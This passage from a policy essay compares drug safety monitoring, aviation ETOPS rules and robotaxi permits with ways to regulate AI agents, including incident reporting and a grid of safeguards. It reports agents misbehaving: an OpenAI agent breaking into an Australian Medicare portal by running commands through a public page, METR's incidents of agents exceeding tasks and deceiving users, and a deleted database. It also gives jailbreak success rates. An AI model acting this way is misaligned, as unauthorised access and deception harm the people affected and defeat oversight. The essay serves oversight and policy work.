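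Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not test this because it had no placebo group. In April 2002 the FDA added the heart findings to Vioxx's label, but sales still reached about $2.5 billion in 2003.

The answer came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In the trial, 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

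By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx, about 20 million of them in the United States. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, which would be 0.4% to 0.7% of its American users. The estimate is rough because it applies risk ratios from trials to a much more varied population.

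Spontaneous reports helped little because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Incident reports about agents will probably miss similar problems. People notice when an agent wipes a database, but if it makes slightly more invoice errors than a clerk would, each error looks ordinary.

Finding harms of that kind requires a comparison group, which software companies can set up far more easily than drug companies. A developer could give a new version of its agent to a random half of its willing customers and compare how often each half has to correct its invoices.

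The Vioxx case also shows the harm that can come from having no agreed threshold. In a 2004 *Lancet* paper, Jüni and colleagues combined the drug's trials and found that results available by the end of 2000 already suggested it raised the risk of heart attack to about 2.3 times that of the comparison groups. Merck disputed the analysis, and a pattern is easier to see in hindsight. But Vioxx stayed on sale for another 45 months. The FDA could have agreed with Merck beforehand how many extra heart attacks would require a placebo trial of the drug's effects on the heart. It would have needed Merck's agreement because it had little power to demand studies of approved drugs until the 2007 law that also created Sentinel.

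### Missing reports and slow withdrawals

Doctors report only a small fraction of the drug reactions they see. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was 85%.

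The share of reactions that go unreported varies too much for a regulator to correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. The middle half of the estimates in that review ran from 82% to 98% unreported, so 100 reports could represent from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. Reporting rates differ even for similar reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, and an Australian hospital that reported 72% of its severe skin reactions.

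Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than prescriptions. The rise may mean that drugs became more harmful or that doctors became more willing to report reactions. Published trials do not supply the missing data, since 27% of the trial articles examined in six leading journals gave no information about severe adverse events.

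*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured how long regulators and companies took to act on adverse reactions to drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

| Median time | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
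|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Part of the improvement is an artifact of the review's cutoff date. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so the review is missing recent drugs that will take decades to withdraw. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that when the first report came sooner after launch, the time from that report to withdrawal was no shorter.

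Case reports are weak support for a step as drastic as withdrawing a drug, but they were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals. For drugs launched since 2000, the share was 35% (9 of 26). Regulators also have milder options, such as adding a warning to the label, advising that certain patients not take the drug, or sending a letter to doctors. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be notifying customers, banning certain uses, or removing a permission.

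### Which AI reporting duties apply

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. They must also report serious incidents, usually to a national authority, but a company that built both the system and its underlying model generally reports to the EU's AI Office.

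The 2026 amendment left it unclear when these duties begin. It postponed the rules defining high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert therefore treats them as binding since 2 August 2026 for makers of some regulated products. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reports too in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

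The central bank's reading is more convincing, because no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies, so the duty applies to nobody before then. The European Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Even then, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce it since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). National Law Review confirms that the amendment did not delay it. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists along with a duty to pass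 on any related pattern of near misses.

| Duty | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028, on the likelier reading |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
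| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also lets members of the public report critical incidents, but it exempts the reports from public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report on the incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The FDA publishes its drug reports with names removed, so any researcher can calculate a reporting ratio, which nobody outside the state government could do with California's files.

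### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an unusually exact account of what followed, based on documents tabled in parliament in November.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then got the Medicare server to run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks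 Australian Medicare Portal*).

| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 8 |

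OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, presumably because of the Hugging Face incident in July. It then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of recording the breach, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day deadline would have cut the delay by more than three weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody knew there was anything to report. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt.

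Patients or doctors often notice a drug reaction and can report it without the manufacturer's help. In this case, the victim noticed nothing, and only the developer had the evidence. For agents like this one, requiring developers to search their logs regularly may matter more than setting a short deadline for reporting what they find.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the largest public collection of cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It contained 44 cases in the summer of 2026. METR scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived. In five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

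The collection is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but it can't show how often. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic and three by OpenAI. That imbalance reflects what the two companies publish more than how their agents behave, and a developer that disclosed nothing would appear to have no incidents. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

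METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would correspond to a confirmatory study of a medicine, though it would explain why one agent misbehaved rather than measure how many agents do.

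### What agents lack

An estimated 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, based on sales and prescription records. Most agents have no comparable figure because of the gaps in usage telemetry. A reporting ratio can flag a suspicious agent without such a figure, but it cannot show whether the agent fails in one session in a thousand or one in a million.

A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 was the same drug as one sold in 1999, so analysts could add up five years of evidence. The agent at PocketOS combined Cursor's software, a Claude model and a credential from Railway, and any of these could have changed within a week. Incident reports would therefore need to record the version of each part and the permissions the agent held. European regulators already ask for the brand name and batch number in reports on vaccines and other biological products, because production can vary.

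Drug regulators in many countries also classify reactions using the same medical dictionary, MedDRA, so a case of liver failure in Tokyo can be counted with one in London. People who collect AI incidents have not agreed on what to count. METR looks for conduct that defies the user, whether or not it does damage, while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts events that directly or indirectly cause harm. The Medicare breach clearly counts as unauthorised access, but it is less clear whether it counts as a harm. A regulator could begin with a few easily recognised categories, such as deleted live data, unapproved payments and the use of credentials that nobody granted.

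No regulator can order a medicine or an AI agent off the market everywhere. Of the 462 medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in a single country. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, which examined 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths, found that 16 were still on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

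Vioxx's manufacturer chose to withdraw it from every market at once. The developer of a hosted model could withdraw it everywhere within hours, because there would be no physical product to collect. If the developer refused, the European Commission could order a recall in the EU, but customers elsewhere could keep using the model.

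## How aircraft and driverless cars earn wider permission

Aviation regulators can expand a company's permission as well as restrict it. They let the company start with limited use, then allow wider use if its record is good. A company that wants wider permission has to collect the evidence for it. By contrast, millions of people may take a medicine within a few years of its approval, and regulators then look for reasons to restrict it.

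### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over the ocean, the pilots have to reach an airport on the other. US rules therefore require such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows more. Flights beyond that limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and its 2007 rule made still longer diversions possible (FAA, 2007).

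The permitted time depends on how often engines shut down in flight. Manufacturers average the shutdown rate over 12 months for each combination of aircraft and engine, using every such aircraft in the world, including those that fly only short routes. eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the limits for this worldwide fleet. Its *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* gives separate limits for individual airlines, and an airline that exceeds them has to review its operations.

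| Permitted diversion | Worldwide limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's limit | Rough chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 (0.02 once all airlines have made the required fixes) | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 420 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 900 million, for 330 minutes |

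The last column is a simplified calculation that uses the worldwide limit:

chance of losing both engines = 2 × r × r × T

Here r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T is the longest permitted diversion in hours. The formula assumes that engines fail independently and that every diversion takes the full time. Because r appears twice, halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter. The permitted diversion could then double, and the risk would still be half its original level.

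A combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that means about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate. Double failures are too rare to measure this way. By the rule of three, confirming the 180-minute figure in the table would take about 1.25 billion flight hours without one. ETOPS is workable because it counts single-engine shutdowns, which are fairly common and one failure short of disaster.

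The airline also has to earn permission. Under the guidance that became law with the 2007 rule, it needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. The FAA could shorten both periods.

Manufacturers can also win approval before an aircraft has a service record. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced early ETOPS, in which the manufacturer shows through analysis and demanding tests that the new aircraft lacks the design flaws of older ones. The manufacturer must then track and resolve every relevant problem for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the shutdown rate is still too high or unstable.

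The FAA once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, and the agency credited better designs and maintenance aimed at staying under the limits. Engines would presumably have improved anyway, but ETOPS gave manufacturers a commercial reason to fix small faults, since a lower rate opened new routes.

### When the shutdown rate rises

An airline must report each shutdown within 96 hours. If its average shutdown rate exceeds the limit, it has 30 days to send the FAA the results of its review and any corrections. If the worldwide rate is too high, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

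The FAA will not revoke an airline's approval solely because its engine-shutdown rate is high, since a small fleet can exceed the limit by chance. In the FAA's example, 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten aircraft accumulate only 73,000, so a single shutdown puts their rate for the year at 0.014. The agency therefore looks at what caused the shutdowns. If several have a common cause or come from a flaw in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

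In April 2018 the FAA cut the permitted diversion time for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018). FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that the agency acted on a report from the engine's manufacturer. The concern was that after one engine failed, the other might fail too if it ran at high thrust throughout a long diversion.

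That would break the table's assumption that failures are independent. A fleet with a very low shutdown rate could still be dangerous if one failure makes the next much more likely, so the FAA was right not to wait for the rate to rise.

### Permits and crash reports for driverless cars

California issues permits for driverless cars in three stages: a company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service. The state's current rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require 50,000 miles in each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

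Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Waymo, a robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A company whose cars drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash could be 95% confident only that their rate was below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. The driving can expose gross faults, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

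Once cars are on the road, federal crash reports add to the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* notes that a crash can qualify if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company can't avoid a report because its system handed control to a person just before the collision.

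The number of reported crashes also depends on the reporting rules. According to Consumer Reports, a 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes when the only reason for reporting them was that a vehicle had to be towed away. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall even if cars became no safer.

Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 crashes on public roads and judged that police would probably have recorded only 22% of them. Of these, 89 involved Waymo and 50 Cruise. But only Waymo's mileage was available, so the institute could not tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often per mile than Waymo's. California's 2026 rules require companies to report their mileage, along with system failures, stranded vehicles and hard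 braking.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, so the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

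Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

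Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would be barely enough to show that Waymo was no worse. Serious injuries are common enough to support a much firmer conclusion and, like engine shutdowns, provide useful evidence years earlier.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but used crash reports required by law, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. A harder problem is that the comparison combines many versions of the software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the mileage argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would weaken the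 statistics. It relies on separate tests and a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. The 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence about how Waymo's cars have performed so far, but weaker evidence about how the next version will perform.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

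Cruise told regulators about the crash, but not clearly about the dragging. A law firm's investigation, reported by Fortune (2024), found that Cruise had meant to play regulators the full video, but connection problems prevented this in some meetings. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself".

On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The state said it did so partly because the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so in effect the state sent it back to the first stage.

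The suspension came 22 days after the crash and didn't depend on a crash rate. One crash would have barely changed Cruise's average, but it revealed a dangerous flaw in how the cars responded to a collision. The misrepresentation was just as serious for a system of earned permission, because the state relied on the company for much of its evidence. California's 2026 rules also allow restrictions short of suspension, such as limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather.

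### What agents would need

A similar scheme could let a payments agent start by drafting payments for a person to send. With a good enough record it could send payments under $100 by itself, and later payments under $10,000.

The scheme would need a unit of use comparable to an engine-hour. Running time and tool calls would both distort the failure rate, since a faster model needs fewer hours for the same work and an agent can split one edit into ten calls. A better unit is an action that affects something outside the agent, such as sending a payment or changing a customer record. The bank or database also records each action, so someone other than the developer can check the total.

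The regulator should then count failures that a second safeguard usually catches. Suppose the agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, and a separate check misses one in 100 of those errors. Then one payment in every million is wrong and gets through. Proving that rate directly would take about three million payments without a loss, but after 100,000 payments the check would have caught about ten errors. The company could plant errors to measure how often the check misses them. But the check must not share the agent's weaknesses. If both run on the same model, both may get the same invoice wrong, and the true risk could be close to one in 10,000.

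Each version of an agent would have to stay unchanged long enough to build up a record. Aviation rules let some of an aircraft's record carry over when it is modified. If the aircraft was approved through early ETOPS, the FAA can let the manufacturer track problems only in the systems it changed. That could work for an agent that gains a new tool, but less well for one that gets a new model, which may behave differently in every task. As in early ETOPS, a new version could keep its permissions without first building a new record if it passed demanding tests, and the developer would then track every failure over its first 100,000 payments.

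Honest counts are harder to get when a low rate brings a reward. Continental and United, which had an interest in how the FAA defined an engine shutdown, objected that the proposed definition could count events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. Their objection may have been fair, but agent developers would have similar reasons to argue for narrow definitions. A low count might also mean only that nobody was reporting failures, as with medicines. A regulator could guard against this by requiring separate reports from the developer and its customers, much as airlines and manufacturers both report shutdowns. It could also copy the 30-second rule by counting failures that occur soon after an agent hands a task back to a person.

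Even an accurate record may not predict how an agent will behave with more power. An engine works the same way whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three, so hours flown on short routes are good evidence about long ones. But an agent that drafts payments well under supervision may meet new kinds of fraud once it can send payments itself, or behave differently if it can tell that nobody is checking. Each wider permission should therefore start with a few customers, and the agent should earn the next permission through its record under the current one.

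Finally, someone must be able to withdraw permission without stopping all useful work. The restricted 787s could still fly shorter routes, and Cruise could still test with safety drivers. A developer could limit a payments agent to drafting payments within seconds, but its customers would again need staff to approve them. A company that had let those staff go would have to stop paying its bills or ask the regulator to let the agent keep making payments.

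## Safeguards that depend on both capability and deployment

A payments agent could earn wider permissions by making careful payments for a year, but that record would be poor evidence about whether its underlying model could hack into a bank. A capability test might answer that question, but it wouldn't show how many banks have connected the agent to their accounts. A regulator that uses both kinds of evidence has to decide how to combine them, which affects how many dangerous agents it catches and how many harmless ones it burdens.

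### Either, both or in sequence

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 agents, of which 100 would cause serious harm without further safeguards. The capability threshold flags 70 of the dangerous agents and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The deployment threshold, based on how widely companies use an agent, flags 60 dangerous agents and 180 harmless ones. The regulator could act when an agent crosses either threshold, or only when it crosses both. The table assumes that among dangerous agents, and among harmless ones, crossing one threshold makes an agent no more likely to cross the other.

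| Rule | Alarms among 100 dangerous agents | Alarms among 900 harmless agents | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Deployment alone | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Either | 88 | 324 | 21% |
| Both | 42 | 36 | 54% |

The "either" rule misses only 12 dangerous agents, but almost four in five of its alarms are false. More than half of the "both" rule's alarms are correct, but it misses 58 dangerous agents. It would probably raise more false alarms in practice, because capable agents tend to attract users even when they are harmless. If 40% of the harmless agents above the capability threshold were also in wide use, instead of 20%, false alarms would double to 72 and only 37% of alarms would be correct.

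A sequence rule attaches a different response to each threshold. When an agent crosses the capability threshold, its developer starts preparing, for instance by building approval steps and finding an auditor. The full safeguards take effect once the agent is also widely used. In the example, the developers of 250 agents would prepare, and 78 of those agents would later need the full safeguards. The "both" rule covers the same 78 agents, but under the sequence rule their developers would already have done most of the work.

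Preparation also allows a higher deployment threshold. In the earlier example, where use doubled every six months, a 20-month delay required a threshold of a tenth of the harmful level. If preparation cut the response from 12 months to 2, the total delay would fall to 10 months, and the threshold could be nearly a third of the harmful level.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes a similar order, in which pre-release evaluations inform the release conditions and the design of safeguards such as monitoring and access control. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra, extending its monitoring after early test results and again at release.

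In the example, a sequence that starts with a test gives no protection against the 30 dangerous agents that the test misses, 18 of which are in wide use. Wide use alone should therefore trigger a new capability test, just as high production volume and exposure can trigger testing of a new chemical in the United States. The regulator would have to retest 162 agents, 144 of them harmless, but a test usually costs much less than the safeguards it might trigger.

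Experience with an agent can also improve the tests. OpenAI, for example, built new evaluations from the failures it saw during limited internal use of a long-running model.

### A grid of safeguards

A regulator can set different rules for different safeguards. The grid below combines three levels of capability with three breadths of deployment. A low-capability agent can make ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, but adds little to what attackers can already do. A medium-capability agent could seriously damage a company or substantially help a skilled attacker. A high-capability agent could cause a catastrophe, or its developer cannot rule out that it could.

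| Tested capability | Only the developer | Up to 1,000 vetted organisations | Anyone who signs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Logging | Logging, approval | Logging, approval, audit |
| Medium | Logging, approval | Logging, approval, identity checks | Logging, approval, identity checks, caps, audit |
| High | Logging, approval, audit | Logging, approval, identity checks, caps, audit | No release |

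"Approval" means a person must approve each irreversible action. Identity checks apply to customers, caps limit how many agents can run at once, and an independent body does the audit. The levels and the figure of 1,000 are illustrative.

Every agent needs logs, because nobody can investigate a failure without them. Approval is required once an agent either reaches medium capability or is deployed outside its developer. Audits have higher thresholds and are required once an agent either reaches high capability or opens to the public. Identity checks are required only when an agent has both customers and a capability they could misuse, because the checks wouldn't help otherwise. Caps also depend on both capability and the number of customers, and a more capable agent needs them at a smaller number of customers.

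An agent with permission to alter the training of later models, or to operate part of an electricity network, should move down at least one row in the grid, to stricter safeguards, even if it did poorly on general tests. The EU chemicals regulation REACH similarly requires more data on a probable carcinogen than on other chemicals produced in the same small quantities.

A developer might also try to move an agent up a row, to lighter safeguards, by training it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI took roughly this approach to release Astra to the public while restricting its most advanced hacking abilities. But the refusals have to withstand people who keep trying. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping, Astra complied with 8.5% of requests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least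 once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect abuse and makes the model refuse more when an account looks risky, so an attacker's real chance should be lower. A regulator should base any change of row on how often attackers get past all these defences combined.

### Three agents in the grid

If five million people use a weak agent to sort email and manage their calendars, it needs logging, approval and an audit. If the agent takes 20 actions a day for each user and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share that Anthropic found in its sample of tool calls, it would take 800,000 irreversible actions a day, but each user would have to approve only about one a week. If one in 10,000 of those actions were a mistake, users would receive 80 mistaken requests a day in total, and people who had grown used to clicking "yes" might approve half of them.

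An auditor could look for those mistakes by comparing versions of the agent and sampling the actions that users approved. Identity checks would add little, because the harm comes from the agent's errors, not its users' intentions. However, if the developer replaced the model with one of medium capability, it would need identity checks and caps for all five million users that same day. The developer should therefore start preparing these safeguards when it gets the new model's test results, and hold back the update until they work.

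Now suppose 300 vetted security firms use an agent with advanced hacking abilities. The grid requires every safeguard short of a ban on release. Much of the protection comes from the small number of customers. If one applicant in 10,000 is an attacker and identity checks stop nine attackers in ten, the chance of admitting at least one attacker among 300 applicants is about 3% without the checks and 0.3% with them. With a million applicants, about ten attackers would get past the checks.

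Identity checks do not stop a criminal who steals a vetted firm's account. If each of the 300 firms had a 0.1% chance of having an account stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26%. Approval would not help either, because the thief could approve the agent's actions. The remaining protections would be the cap, which limits how many agents the thief can run, and the logs, if someone outside the firm checks them during the attack.

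A strong agent that only its developer uses has no customers to vet, but it still needs logging, approval and an independent audit. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face break-in clearly supports this view. A developer should require approval for any action that gives an agent new internet access or changes how the company trains a later model.

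In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that models train without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even a fast stop cannot replace advance approval for irreversible actions.

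Auditors also need documentation to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company calls that an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A developer that could not meet the grid's requirements for a strong internal agent would have to stop the work, much as OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level.

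### Partial versions already in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes some requirements depend on deployment, but not consistently. At the High level in cybersecurity, requirements apply to both external release and large-scale internal use. At the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before external release but has no matching requirement for internal use. At the High level in AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

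*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. Its author would tentatively require them for internal use of models that reach High in self-improvement too. This would be sensible, because a model that can do a research engineer's work is likely to be most useful, and have the most access, inside the company that developed it. The framework's table of thresholds also gives no number for "large-scale" internal use, so outsiders cannot tell when the safeguards become mandatory.

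With Astra, OpenAI applied its protections against unauthorised actions to both internal development and outside use. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. This is practical because there may be nobody present to approve the action.

#### Staged access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme bases what customers can do on how much the company knows about them. TechRound quotes OpenAI as saying that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence.

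The first testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to admit more customers once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot check that condition, whereas an airline knows which engine-shutdown rate will trigger a review. OpenAI could have promised, for example, to widen access only after 10,000 test sessions in which auditors found no unauthorised attack. By the rule of three, this would give 95% confidence that such attacks occurred in fewer than about one in 3,000 sessions, provided that later customers used the model in the same way.

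#### Risk indicators and control indicators

Campos and colleagues pair a threshold for a model's danger with a threshold for the quality of its safeguards. They call the first measure the key risk indicator and the second the key control indicator.

Risk indicators and control indicators can both come from tests or real-world data. A risk indicator could be a model's score on hacking tasks, or an increase in criminals' use of language models. A control indicator could be a model's score on a jailbreak test, or the number of interactions each month in which users bypass the safeguards.

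The monthly number depends on use as well as on the safeguards, which makes it helpful for joining the two thresholds. If a regulator will tolerate T failures a month and people make n attempts to defeat the safeguards, the failure rate has to satisfy

failure rate ≤ T / n

If the tolerance is 100 failures a month and there are a million attempts a month, the safeguards can fail at most once in 10,000 attempts. If wider deployment brings ten million attempts a month, they can fail at most once in 100,000. A developer whose safeguards still failed once in 10,000 attempts would then cross the threshold without any change to the model.

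Companies have written very little of this down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the company, and nine scored that low for monitoring new risks after deployment. The median overall score was 18%, but a company that copied the best practice in each area would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

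The study assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company may do more than it has promised. Some companies have also rewritten their frameworks since the study. But customers and regulators cannot hold a company to a threshold it has not published.

#### Singapore's principles for agents

Singapore has focused on how organisations build and run agents. At an international meeting it organised in May 2026, experts from companies, governments and universities discussed ten principles for managing the risks. Under these principles, each agent should have only the privileges it needs and a traceable identity, and people should be able to interrupt it. Other principles cover audits, human oversight and the stability of multi-agent systems.

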